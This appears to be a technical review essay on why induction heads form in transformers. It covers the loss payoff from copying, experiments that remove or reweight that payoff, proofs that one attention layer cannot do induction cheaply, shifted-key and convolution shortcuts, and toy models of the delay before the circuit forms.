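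The score's coefficient for reliability is 2.65 times its coefficient for frequency. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.3 gives as many successful repeats as a frequency of 0.3 with a reliability of 0.1, but heads formed only in the first case. No heads formed at a reliability of 0.1, whatever the frequency.

The payoff formula predicts this asymmetry. With a baseline probability of 0.05, the first combination allows a reduction of 0.032 nats per token and the second only 0.006, because most of its repeats are misses. If heads formed in response to the number of repeated pairs alone, the outcome would be the same for both.

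A larger payoff doesn't always mean a stronger head, however. Aoyama and colleagues also measured logit attribution, how much a head's output directly raises the logit of the token to be copied. This measure gives nearly the same boundary, but when frequency and reliability are both 0.9, the heads score only moderately on it, and lower than in some datasets with less repetition.

### Does a fixed payoff mark the boundary?

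If the circuit forms above a fixed payoff, every point on the boundary should have the same payoff. Aoyama and colleagues did not calculate payoffs, so the figures below come from applying the earlier formula, f × KL(r‖p), to three points on the fitted boundary.

| Payoff in nats per token | f = 0.01, r = 0.89 | f = 0.1, r = 0.37 | f = 0.9, r = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If p = 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
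| If p = 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The payoff is roughly constant along the boundary if p is 0.1, as a fixed threshold requires, but grows sevenfold from one end to the other if p is 0.01. Whether the results fit a fixed threshold therefore depends on p, which measures how well the baseline already predicts the earlier continuation, and nobody has reported it for these datasets.

The stated frequencies cause a second difficulty. A copied token is itself a token that has already appeared, so each hit adds another repeat beyond those that the stated frequency calls for. Going by the published algorithm, the chance that the next token is a repeat is r + (1 − r)f after a repeated token and f after any other. In a long sequence, the actual frequency would settle at

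- actual frequency = f / (1 − r(1 − f))

For f = 0.01 and r = 0.89 this is 0.084, more than eight times the stated value. The second half of each sequence has only 32 tokens and starts without any repeats to build on, so its average is lower, about 0.065. Counting the first half as well, about 3% of all tokens are repeats. The same calculation gives 7% for the middle point and 46% for the last one. These frequencies change the table:

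| Payoff in nats per token | f = 0.01, r = 0.89 | f = 0.1, r = 0.37 | f = 0.9, r = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated actual frequency | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| If p = 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| If p = 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The payoff is nearly constant at p = 0.01 but falls by a factor of more than six at p = 0.1. The grid is therefore compatible with a fixed threshold but doesn't confirm one.

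The published statistics narrow down p only a little. Aoyama and colleagues report that, under bigram statistics sampled from natural text, the average uncertainty about the next token is about 6.2 bits. If the earlier continuation was an ordinary draw from those statistics, a bigram table gives it an average probability of at least 2^(−6.2), or about 0.014. The average is probably well above that, because real bigram distributions are very uneven. It probably also differs across the grid, because at a high frequency most tokens in the second half have already appeared in the first, and a one-layer model can use this by raising the probability of every token already in the context.

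Settling this would require a matched one-layer model for each dataset. At every repeated token, the experimenter would record the total probability the model gives to all earlier continuations, because any of them counts as a success in these datasets. As before, it is safer to calculate the payoff separately for groups of similar positions and add up the results. If the totals agree along the boundary, a fixed threshold is plausible. If they differ by a factor of several, something besides the payoff determines whether the heads form.

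### Short contexts and ordinary text

Shortening the context also lowers the payoff, because a short context contains few repeats. Aoyama and colleagues trained the same two-layer architecture on natural text with contexts of 4 to 2,048 tokens. No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

Too little training doesn't explain this, because each model trained on 1 billion tokens, and at a context size of 64 with the same batch size, the heads began to form after about 21 million. But a weak head could have gone unnoticed at the shortest context sizes, where there are so few positions that random attention often lands on the right one. The researchers calculated that a score would need to reach 0.72 at a context size of 4, and 0.16 at 16, to stand out from chance.

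Besides the box plot mentioned earlier, Aoyama and colleagues list average frequencies and reliabilities for this text. Comparing them with the boundary from the grid gives an unexpected result:

| Context size | Frequency | Reliability | Reliability at the grid's boundary | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.48 | None |
| 32 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.37 | None, or very weak |
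| 64 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.30 | Form |
| 1,024 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.21 | Form |

Natural text falls short of the boundary at every length in the table, yet heads form at 64 tokens and above. At 64 tokens, its average reliability is below 0.1, a level at which no model in the grid formed heads, and below the minimum of 0.1 to 0.15 that the researchers guessed for natural text.

This is probably because the generated datasets apply the same repetition rate to every token, while in real text some tokens repeat far more reliably than others. In real text, a head can therefore remove much more loss than the averages suggest, as in the earlier example with names and common words. Aoyama and colleagues leave open how well a uniform rate imitates natural language. The fitted boundary is too strict for predicting whether heads will form on a real corpus.

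### Removing the reward for copying

Short contexts change more than the payoff, since they also remove everything else a model could learn from distant text. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, kept the text unchanged and altered the loss. Their method, HAPAX, omits the loss on any token that completes a pair already seen in the same context. If "James Bond" has appeared once, the second "Bond" stays in the text as input, but the model's prediction of it doesn't count toward the loss.

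They trained a 1-billion-parameter model this way and compared it with an ordinary ("vanilla") model trained on the same text. HAPAX ignored the loss on 13.2 billion of the 41.7 billion training tokens, or 31.7%.

By the end of training, the HAPAX model's copying accuracy, measured by having it continue a repeated sequence of 25 random tokens, was 66% lower in relative terms than the vanilla model's. A control run ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, accuracy was 93.5% for the control, 93.7% for the vanilla model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model, so copying fell because of which tokens were ignored, not how many.

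Induction heads mostly failed to develop in the HAPAX model. Only one head reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, and it took about 1,800 steps to do so, whereas 12 of the vanilla model's 128 heads suddenly rose above that score. Many of the HAPAX heads that attended to the right token failed to copy it. Of the ten with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, compared with two of the top ten in the vanilla model.

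The main comparison uses a single random seed. With two further seeds, run on different hardware and at a different numerical precision, the vanilla models had 8 and 9 such heads and the HAPAX models had 1 and 2. A pair of larger models, with 2.8 billion parameters, showed a similar loss of copying.

HAPAX still rewarded some near-copies because it treats tokens such as "National" with and without a space before it as unrelated. A stricter version also ignored pairs made of similar tokens, 52.5% of the total, and reduced copying accuracy by 89%. Some of the remaining prefix matching may not need any reward. When Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of a layer with working previous-token heads into a model with random weights, the highest prefix-matching score in the untrained later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122.

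HAPAX penalizes copying as well as removing its reward, because it leaves hits out of the loss but keeps misses. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared twice, the loss leaves out a third "Mrs Dursley" but still counts "Mrs Potter". The earlier continuation is therefore wrong at every repeated token that counts, so the effective reliability is zero. Copying can only raise this loss, while suppressing the earlier continuation lowers it by 0.05 nats per miss if that continuation's baseline probability is 0.05, and by 0.29 if it is 0.25. This would explain why some heads lower the probability of the right token, and why the model got worse at continuing repeated natural text as training went on. Şahin and colleagues attribute that decline to a growing incentive not to repeat.

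The heads thus mostly fail to form when training penalizes copying. This is strong evidence that the loss on hits matters, but it doesn't show what would happen if copying made no difference to the loss. A neutral version would ignore the loss after every repeated token, whether or not the old continuation returns. But Aoyama and colleagues count roughly 70% of tokens as repeats at a context size of 2,048 in the Pile, the collection these models trained on, so the model would learn from less than a third of the text.

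For the same reason, the difference in loss between the vanilla model and HAPAX doesn't measure the payoff. At step 5,000, the validation loss was 2.67 nats for the vanilla model, 2.70 for the random control and 3.76 for HAPAX. The 1.09-nat gap between vanilla and HAPAX includes the damage from actively suppressing repeats. It also includes loss on common pairs such as "of the", which HAPAX stops rewarding after their first appearance in a context even though a bigram table predicts them.

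### Which in-context abilities survive

The HAPAX models also show how much of in-context learning depends on copying. Şahin and colleagues gave each model prompts with five worked examples. HAPAX did much worse than the vanilla model on tasks where the answer was already in the prompt. When the task was to pick the first item from a list of three, HAPAX was right 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the vanilla model.

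Other tasks needed a new answer, such as the capital of a country after five examples with other countries. Over 34 such tasks, HAPAX averaged 19.5% and the vanilla model 20.6%. Copying can still help on these tasks if the right answer happens to appear among the examples. Excluding those cases, HAPAX averaged 22.1% and the vanilla model 15.1%.

Sentiment classification shows the effect clearly, because the examples often contain the right label by chance. The vanilla model scored 64.6% on the ordinary prompts and 2.7% when none of the examples had the right label. HAPAX scored 17.4% and 36.8%, respectively. The averages are low, and both models were close to zero on some translation tasks, so the comparison shows that HAPAX kept up with the vanilla model, not that either performed well.

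In the two additional vanilla runs, the in-context learning score rose to a peak of 0.45 nats at step 1,600 and then stayed near 0.42, close to the values that Olsson and colleagues found. In the HAPAX runs, it stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then turned negative. When the score includes only tokens that copying can't predict, the vanilla model has no sudden jump and the two models' scores are statistically indistinguishable. The jump therefore comes mainly from copying, and its absence doesn't mean that a model has failed to learn tasks from examples.

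### Keeping or raising the payoff

So far, there is good evidence that the payoff is necessary for induction heads to form, although the neutral case hasn't been tested. To show that the payoff is also sufficient, researchers have to keep it high, or raise it, and find that the heads form.

Şahin and colleagues did the first of these by accident when, before settling on HAPAX, they tried to prevent copying by acting on the heads directly, which left the payoff in place. They first added a penalty for the prefix-matching attention pattern on the training text. The pattern weakened, but the model still learned to copy by attending to a neighboring position and reading the information from there. In another attempt, they reset the weights of any head whose prefix-matching score exceeded 0.3. The 160-million-parameter model then formed three times as many high-scoring heads as it would have without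 the resets. When they also reset the optimizer's record of past gradients for those heads, training got stuck and prefix-matching scores rose in every head.

In these cases, the reduction in loss from copying was enough to bring it back. But the resets left the rest of the model intact, including any previous-token heads with lower scores, so training only had to rebuild the second half of the circuit.

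A more gradual test changes the weight of hits in the loss. If each hit has weight w and every other token has weight 1, the effective reliability becomes wr / (wr + 1 − r). HAPAX is the case w = 0. In the earlier example with f = 0.5, r = 0.3 and p = 0.05, the payoff was 0.16 nats per token. If p stays the same, doubling the weight of hits raises the payoff to 0.41, and halving the weight lowers it to 0.05.

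Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, ran this kind of experiment on a language model with 3 million parameters. They first estimated how giving each token slightly more weight would change how far each attention head's parameters could vary without raising the loss. One pattern in these estimates linked repeated sequences in the text to the induction circuit. They then trained new models on data reweighted along this pattern. Giving the relevant tokens more weight made the circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it.

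A theory based on the payoff predicts this, in both directions. But Wang and Murfet selected the tokens by their estimated effect on the circuit, not by how much copying reduces their loss. Selecting hits instead, and reporting the payoff in nats, would test the theory more directly.

The timing of the extra weight may matter too. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) shows that the same data can help at one stage of training and hurt at another, in a small linear network that learns the features of animals and plants. Leaving out "dog" for 100 epochs hurt the learning of "cat" most around epoch 3,000 and helped it most around epoch 6,000. The network wasn't a transformer and had no induction heads, so the result only suggests trying the extra weight at several stages when testing the payoff.

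*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) masked 95% of the training samples during the 100 steps in which induction heads were emerging, and the heads continued to develop. The paper suggests that the heads depend on suitable text accumulating steadily throughout training. Changing the payoff late or only briefly may therefore show no effect, even if the payoff is necessary for the heads to form.

### A large payoff without prefix matching

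Another experiment by Aoyama and colleagues poses the clearest challenge to sufficiency. They replaced the bigram statistics of English with nine artificial sets and again imposed chosen frequencies and reliabilities. In three of the nine, each token was drawn independently of the one before it, and no head reached a high prefix-matching score even when frequency and reliability were both 0.9.

The payoff there is very large. If all 10,000 tokens are equally likely, a bigram table that ignores the imposed repeats gives an earlier continuation a probability of 0.0001, and the formula gives 7.2 nats per token. This falls to 3.9 with the estimated actual frequency over the whole sequence, about 0.49. A one-layer model is a stronger baseline because it can learn that nearly every token in the second half comes from the 32 or so in the first half, which makes p about 0.03. Copying could still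 remove about 1.4 nats per token, ten times the highest estimate for the boundary.

This result counts against the claim that a large payoff always produces standard induction heads, but not against the weaker claim that it produces some kind of copying. By logit attribution, these models contain heads that copy, and they predict the next token in repeated random sequences well, even though they lack the usual attention pattern. Aoyama and colleagues can't explain this and suggest that the heads may use a different mechanism. One candidate is attention to a neighboring position, as in the penalty experiment of Şahin and colleagues.

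Datasets with much less repetition in the same experiment give a second reason for doubt. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed with only one of the nine sets of statistics. In that set, as in natural language, a few tokens were very common, each token affected the next, and tokens fell into categories with similar continuations. Other sets had the same frequency and reliability and almost the same average uncertainty about the next token, but produced no heads, and here the other measures agree. Average uncertainty doesn't determine p, so the payoffs may have differed. Measuring p in these datasets would show whether the payoff explains the difference or whether the structure of the text itself matters.

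## Checking whether a single attention layer could earn the same

If copying removes a lot of loss, training will probably produce some way of copying, but this doesn't explain why the method that forms uses two layers. For that, the two-layer circuit would also have to remove more loss than any single-layer alternative. Checking this means listing the alternatives and finding how much loss each could remove and what drawbacks it would have.

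### The one-layer alternatives

| Mechanism | Repeats it can predict | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Crude copying | Those that general statistics make plausible | Ordinary skip-trigram heads |
| Copying from a fixed distance | Those at exactly that distance | One head per distance |
| Brute-force induction | All | About one head per position |
| Induction with shifted keys | All | A small change to the architecture |

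A trained one-layer model already does as much crude copying as training finds worthwhile, so a matched one-layer baseline accounts for it.

Copying from a fixed distance works only on very regular text. On the sequence A B A, a head can predict B by attending one position back. Xu, Cheng and colleagues point out in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) that a model can learn this rule from very short sequences and then fail on A B C A.

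Brute-force induction gives the right answer but needs as many heads as the text has tokens. One head writes every token in the text except the first. Each earlier position also gets a head, which checks whether the current token is there and, if it isn't, attends to the following position and cancels that token. In A B C D A, the first head writes B, C, D and A, and the others cancel C, D and A, which leaves B. A text of 512 tokens would need 512 heads. With only 12 heads, the layer could check the 11 most recent positions and would miss any repeat further back.

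### How large a single layer has to be

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that any one-layer solution has to grow with the length of the text. In their version of the task, the model must output, at every position, the token that followed the latest earlier occurrence of the current one, or a special symbol if there is none. Their theorem covers a transformer with h heads, embedding dimension m and p bits of precision. If it has one layer and solves the task for sequences of n tokens over a three-symbol alphabet, then

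- h × m × p = Ω(n)

which means that the product must be at least some constant times n. With two layers, h and m can stay constant while p grows only with the logarithm of n, provided the alphabet has at most n symbols.

The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has k bits, and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. If she can send only one message, it must contain at least k bits, because Bob might want any of them.

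1. Alice and Bob build a sequence of n = 2k + 1 tokens. Each of Alice's bits follows a token that Bob chooses, and the sequence ends with "?".
2. Bob chooses "?" before the bit he wants and 0 before the others. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the sequence is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?.
3. At the final "?", a transformer that solves the task outputs the token that followed the earlier "?", which is Bob's bit.
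4. Each head's output is a weighted average over all the tokens. In a single layer, a token's key and value depend only on that token and its position, so Alice can work out her tokens' share without knowing Bob's choices. For each head, she sends their average value and total weight, which takes about m × p bits, times a constant.
5. Bob adds his own tokens' share and computes the transformer's output. Alice's message was therefore enough, so it must have contained at least k bits, and h × m × p must be at least a constant times k.

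A second attention layer helps, because the first layer can copy each of Bob's tokens into the position after it. The second layer's keys at Alice's positions then depend on Bob's choices, so Alice can no longer compute her share alone. An MLP layer after a single attention layer doesn't help, because the theorem already allows any function at that stage.

The theorem describes how the required size grows, but it doesn't show that a particular model is too small. The small models of Olsson and colleagues had 12 heads per layer and 768 dimensions, so with 16-bit numbers h × m × p is about 147,000. The minimum from the proof is less than 4,096 for their 8,192-token contexts. A larger vocabulary would raise that minimum, since each of Alice's tokens could carry more than one bit.

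*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves a different limit for chains of lookups, in which each result is the starting point for the next. A one-layer attention-only transformer with k heads can't solve a chain of k + 1 lookups, so a single head can't solve a chain of two. Ordinary induction takes only one lookup, so this result doesn't rule it out.

### Approximate solutions on natural text

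The theorem requires a model to be right on every sequence, but a language model can reduce its loss without meeting that requirement. The communication argument extends to partial success if Alice's bits and Bob's choice are random. Without a message, Bob's average loss on the bit is at least 0.69 nats. To bring it down to L, he needs a message of at least k × (1 − L/0.69) bits. On random sequences, removing half of the loss therefore takes at least half as many bits as removing all of it, so an approximate solution still needs a long message.

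Sanford and colleagues also cite an average-case result from *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) about function composition, a related task that resembles a chain of two lookups.

Natural text would require a one-layer model to carry far less information than the worst case of random bits. A chapter about the Dursleys may repeat only a few dozen pairs that a bigram table doesn't already predict, and crude copying can handle some of them. Neither proof shows how this lower requirement translates into nats per token.

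A more direct test is to widen the one-layer model and see whether it can match the two-layer model's loss. Suppose a two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has a loss of 3.90 nats per token, while one-layer models with 24, 48 and 96 heads have losses of 4.10, 4.07 and 4.055. The second doubling reduces the loss by half as much as the first. If the gains keep halving, widening will never bring the loss below 4.04, so the second layer removes at least 0.14 nats per token that extra width cannot. The pattern could break once the layer is wide enough for brute-force induction, but that would take hundreds of heads.

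### Two layers are enough for longer matches

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each can match the last k tokens, for any k, instead of only the last one. They can then predict the next token from how often each token followed those k tokens earlier in the text. This is the natural way to predict a Markov chain of order k, a sequence in which the next token depends only on the last k. Earlier constructions needed either three layers or a number of heads that grew with k.

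The first-layer head attends to the k preceding tokens with weights proportional to 3, 9, 27 and so on, starting with the nearest. For k = 2, the preceding pair A B gives a mixture of three quarters A and one quarter B, and B A gives the reverse, so the mixture records the order. An MLP layer then computes the corresponding mixture for the last k tokens, including the current one. The second-layer head compares the two mixtures and attends most where they match exactly.

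The MLP layer matters here because two attention-only layers with one head each can't match four or more tokens, as *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) shows under one assumption about the model.

The construction shows what is possible but doesn't establish what a language model of ordinary size would learn. For a vocabulary of S tokens, it needs an embedding dimension of 6S + 3, or about 393,000 for the vocabulary of Olsson and colleagues. The paper's proof about training covers only one-token matches, in a simplified model where gradient descent adjusts how the first head's attention depends on position and how sharp the second head's attention is.

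### A task that only seems to need composition

Finding a multi-layer circuit in a trained model doesn't prove that the task needs several layers. In indirect object identification, for example, a model given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should predict "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. GPT-2 small does this with several kinds of heads in sequence.

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a symbolic version of the task with six names and a fixed layout, in which two different names are followed by one of them again. A single layer with two heads solved it perfectly. One head mainly raised the scores of both names, while the other mainly raised the right name's score and lowered the wrong one's, so their effects on the wrong name canceled out. A single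 layer with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%.

This success depends on the task being simple. There are only 60 possible sequences, every training batch contained all of them, and the names always appear in the same places. Induction in ordinary text is harder because the answer depends on which token came just before which, and their positions vary. The brute-force method also works by adding tokens and canceling the wrong ones, but it needs a head for every position.

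### Giving one layer access to the previous token

Standard attention can't perform induction in one layer with just a few heads, because a token's key doesn't include the token before it. Olsson and colleagues removed this obstacle with "smeared keys". Each head learns a number α and uses it to blend the key at position j with the previous one:

- new key(j) = σ(α) × key(j) + (1 − σ(α)) × key(j − 1)

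Here σ(α) lies between 0 and 1, and the first token's key stays the same. In the "Dursley" example, suppose the query at the new "urs" scores 10 against the key for "urs" and 0 against any other. If σ(α) is 0.1, the original "ley" scores 9, because its key is now mostly that of "urs". The original "urs" scores 1. The head therefore attends to "ley" about 3,000 times as much as to the original "urs", and it can copy "ley" without a previous-token head.

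Smearing the keys lets one-layer models make the jump in the in-context learning score and makes the jump come earlier in two-layer models. Olsson and colleagues write that it also comes earlier in larger models, but they present results only for one and two layers. The communication argument doesn't work with smeared keys, because the key at each of Alice's positions includes one of Bob's tokens.

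Xu and colleagues applied the same idea to both keys and values, which adds four learned numbers per head. They proved that one such layer can represent their version of induction exactly. In a test on random sequences where every repeated token had the same continuation as before, a standard one-layer transformer did poorly. One layer with shifted keys and values learned the task perfectly, and much faster than a standard two-layer model with twice as many parameters. Expanding the standard model to as many as four layers didn't make it learn faster.

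The shift didn't help with memorizing fixed three-token sequences, so its advantage seems specific to looking things up in the context. Xu and colleagues also trained language models with 2.9 billion and 19 billion parameters using the shift, and report better performance or faster learning. Those results show that the shift is useful at scale, but not how the models perform induction.

### Does a separate previous-token head still form?

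Short convolutions provide a similar shortcut. They mix each position with the few positions before it, and several alternatives to the transformer include them. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, examined what these models learn on a recall task. Each text contains 32 pairs of a key and a value, followed by one of the keys, and the model must supply its value. (These keys are tokens in the text, not the key vectors of an attention head.)

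To locate the mechanism, they changed the relevant key in the text, then restored the original internal state at a single position just before the second layer. In attention models, restoring the state at the value's position recovered the right answer. The first layer had therefore stored the key there, as a previous-token head does. In most versions of Mamba, a model that updates a fixed-size memory as it reads, the right answer returned only when they restored the state at the final token, so the first layer had already finished the lookup.

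Mamba's convolution normally covers four positions. The model still learned the task when the convolution covered two, but performance fell close to zero when it covered only one or was removed. Mamba therefore needs the convolution to give it access to the previous token. The mechanism isn't identical to induction with smeared keys, since the convolution rarely moved the key's information to the value.

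Removing the convolutions had a different effect on a second task, where a key and its value need not be next to each other. Without them, Mamba lost its one-layer solution and instead learned a two-layer induction mechanism like that of attention models.

Adding layers may also help for reasons unrelated to composition. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) proves that, in a simplified Mamba, several layers can recall as well as one layer with a proportionally larger memory. Four layers with a memory size of 16 match one layer with a size of 64, so the extra layers add memory rather than a new operation.

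These recall experiments don't show whether previous-token heads disappear from language models with shifted keys or convolutions. These heads also help predict common three-token sequences, so they could form for that reason even if they are no longer necessary for induction.

A bump in the loss isn't enough to tell whether a single attention layer can reduce the loss as much as induction heads do. In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025), a one-layer attention model shows a bump like the one that accompanies induction heads, even though its accuracy on a recall task barely changes.

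### Competition for heads

Even when a second layer helps, the induction circuit takes up heads that could do something else. Elhage and colleagues speculated that a couple of induction heads outcompete some of the skip-trigram heads, which still make up most of the second layer. A stricter test would be whether the circuit removes more loss than the same number of skip-trigram heads would.

Suppose one more skip-trigram head would remove 0.01 nats per token, and a circuit of one previous-token head and two induction heads removes 0.15. Three skip-trigram heads would remove about 0.03 nats, so the circuit removes 0.12 more with the same number of heads. If a third induction head would remove only another 0.005 nats, adding a skip-trigram head instead would reduce the loss more. This would explain why a model forms only a few induction heads.

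Training one-layer models with 21 and 24 heads and comparing their losses would give an estimate of how much three extra skip-trigram heads reduce training loss. The number of heads in the induction circuit is less certain. The corrected diagram from Elhage and colleagues shows that two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, so the circuit is larger than it first appeared. But previous-token heads are also useful without induction, so counting them entirely as part of the circuit would overstate its size.

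In larger models, each additional skip-trigram head probably reduces the loss by less, because other heads already cover the most useful rules. Using a head for composition instead therefore sacrifices less. This fits a suggestion from Olsson and colleagues that large models have room for kinds of composition that small ones don't.

### Two explanations for the depth

The results so far suggest that training may produce a deeper circuit when the extra depth removes enough loss, or it may produce the shallowest mechanism the architecture allows.

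The second explanation is wrong if it means that training stops at the first shallow mechanism that works, because two-layer models form induction heads even though crude copying already works to some extent. A weaker version, that training produces the shallow mechanism when a shallow and a deep one remove the same amount of loss, is more plausible. The Mamba results fit this version, but they also fit the first explanation, since a two-layer circuit has little loss left to remove once a convolution makes one-layer lookup possible. Training may settle on the shallow mechanism simply because it forms first, as the fast learning with shifted keys and values suggests.

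Even the weaker version has a counterexample. Adhikari also trained a model with two layers and one head in each. Its two heads could have worked independently, as in the one-layer model's solution, but it learned to compose them. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's queries lowered accuracy by about 100%, and removing it from the values lowered accuracy by 93%. The eight-layer model that Akyürek and colleagues examined used heads in three successive stages to match two tokens, although two layers can be enough. Both models learned artificial tasks, but they show that training doesn't reliably find the shallowest solution.

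The first explanation therefore fits the evidence better, provided we count only the loss removed beyond what the best one-layer alternative could remove. Varying the percentage of positions with shifted keys could test it further, by showing how much loss has to remain before a two-layer circuit forms. If a random 80% of positions have shifted keys, a single layer can find about 80% of the repeats. If finding all the repeats would remove 0.15 nats per token, that leaves about 0.03 for a two-layer circuit to remove. Because previous-token heads have other uses, experimenters should check whether a later head uses their output in its keys, not just whether they exist.

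## How training reaches a circuit whose parts earn little alone

A two-layer circuit may take a long time to form during training, even if it removes more loss than any one-layer alternative. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to the slope of the loss at the current weights, regardless of how much loss the finished circuit would remove. The circuit's two heads depend on each other, so early in training, when both are weak, improving either one alone barely lowers the loss.

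### Two strengths that multiply

A toy model with only two numbers shows how this causes a delay. It is an illustration and leaves out nearly everything else about transformers. Let a be the strength of the induction head and b the strength of the previous-token head, where 0 means absent and 1 means fully formed. Suppose that together they lower the loss by

- G × a × b

so that G is the payoff of the finished circuit. If each strength grows at a rate equal to the slope of the loss, then

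- da/dt = G × b
- db/dt = G × a

From a starting value of 0.01, both strengths grow as 0.01 × e^(Gt). They reach 1 when e^(Gt) is 100, which takes 4.6/G units of time. (The number of training updates in one unit depends on the learning rate.)

The loss barely changes for most of that time. Halfway through, both strengths are 0.1 and the loss has fallen by 1% of G. Three quarters of the reduction comes in the last 0.7/G units of time, as the strengths rise from 0.5 to 1. A plot of the loss would show a long plateau and then a sudden drop, although both strengths grow at the same percentage rate throughout.

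The delay is much shorter if one part already exists for another reason. Previous-token heads, for example, also help predict common three-token sequences. If b stays at 0.5, a takes about 2/G to reach 1, or about 1.4/G if b grows from there. Even a small separate benefit shortens the delay. If both strengths start at 0.01 again, but a fully formed previous-token head would remove 0.1 × G of loss by itself, the circuit forms after 2.9/G, over a third sooner than without that benefit.

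In the two-layer models of Olsson and colleagues, smeared keys also made the in-context learning score jump earlier. These keys do the previous-token head's job from the start of training.

If both strengths start at exactly zero, neither ever grows. This is a saddle point, where the slope is zero even though the loss would fall if both strengths rose together.

### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

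*What needs to go right for an induction head?* studies this kind of delay in a small network with two attention layers. The network reads two images, each followed by a label, then a third image of the same class as one of the first two, and must give the matching label. The labels change at random between sequences, so memorizing them doesn't help. The loss first settles at 0.69 nats, where the network gives each of the two labels a probability of 0.5. Induction heads then form, and the loss falls to nearly zero.

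The experimenters retrained the network several times, each time supplying some of the circuit's computations in finished form from the start, which they call clamping. To keep the circuit simple, they left only one head active in the second layer.

| Computations supplied from the start | Course of the loss |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 updates |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
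| Everything the first layer does | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 updates |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 updates |
| The first layer and copying | Nearly smooth decline |
| The first layer and the matching of queries to keys | Smooth decline |

Supplying only the attention to the previous token hardly helps, because the first-layer head must still learn to copy that token's content forward before its half of the circuit is complete.

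The experimenters conclude that the delay comes from the interaction of three parts: the first layer, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label to the output. In the toy model, the loss falls by G × a × b × c, where a, b and c are the strengths of the three parts. If all three start at 0.01, the circuit takes 99/G to form. Fixing one strength at 1 cuts this to 4.6/G, and fixing two cuts it to 1/G and removes the plateau. The measured differences are smaller, but they cover only how long the drop lasts, and a real head's strength isn't a single number.

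Clamping can also show which part of the circuit causes a delay. When the experimenters added more image classes, the circuit formed later because matching, but not copying, took longer to learn. When they added more labels, only copying took longer. They suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models for the same reason.

Gains in final accuracy don't explain the number of induction heads in this network either. With all eight second-layer heads active, several became induction heads, but removing any one of them after training lowered accuracy by about 1% at most. A network with a single active second-layer head still learned the task, but more slowly, so the extra heads speed up training.

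### A partial solution that helps

In both of these accounts, a part of the circuit becomes easier to learn once the others work. *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) describes how this can happen in sequence. In one setting, a network with two attention layers and a classifier reads eight items, each followed by one of 32 possible labels, and then has to label a target item. It first learns slowly to guess among the eight labels in the context, which lowers the loss from about 3.47 nats (ln 32) to 2.08 (ln 8). An induction head then forms abruptly.

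Reddy reproduces this course with three numbers. Let u be the strength of the first layer's attention to the previous token, v the strength of the second layer's matching, and w the classifier's ability to turn an attended label into a prediction. With N pairs in the context and K possible labels, the loss is

- loss = ln(1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (K − N)e^(−z′))
- z = w × (e^y − 1)/(e^y + 2N)
- z′ = w × e^y/(e^y + 2N)
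- y = v × e^u/(e^u + N)

Here z measures how well the network separates the right label from the others in the context, and z′ how well it separates it from labels that aren't in the context. The parameters u, v and w all start at zero, where the loss is ln K. At that point the loss has a nonzero slope only in w, because v affects the loss only when w is above zero, and u affects it only when v is also above zero. So w grows first, as the network learns to guess among the labels in the context. Once w is large enough, better attention lowers the loss noticeably, and v and u rise quickly.

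To see whether the guessing stage is necessary, Reddy removed it by using only eight labels and including all of them in every context. Guessing among the labels in the context is then no better than guessing among all labels, and w also starts with a slope of zero. In a simplified version of the network, two of six training runs formed a working circuit, while the other four slowly approached a worse solution. The full network also failed to learn the task reliably. An induction head would remove the same 2.08 nats beyond guessing with or without the guessing stage, so the size of that reduction can't explain the difference in learning.

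### A partial solution that gets in the way

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* reports evidence that a simple solution can delay a better one. In its main experiment, two-layer attention-only transformers learned to predict Markov chains, mostly with two or three symbols. Each sequence had its own random transition probabilities, so a model had to infer them from the context. As in the paper's experiment with longer matches, the models first counted how often each symbol had occurred. Only after a long plateau did they start counting which symbols had followed the current one. A one-layer transformer never made this change.

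The experimenters then trained transformers on chains where the counts of single symbols carried no information. These transformers learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original chains.

Their analysis of a simplified model suggests a reason. The first training step moves the second layer toward matching symbols, but it moves the first layer mainly toward the current position instead of the previous one. If the second layer develops slowly, the model in effect counts single symbols. The first layer moves strongly toward the previous position only at the second step, when the second layer has partly formed. The initial shift toward the current position is much weaker on chains where the counts are uninformative.

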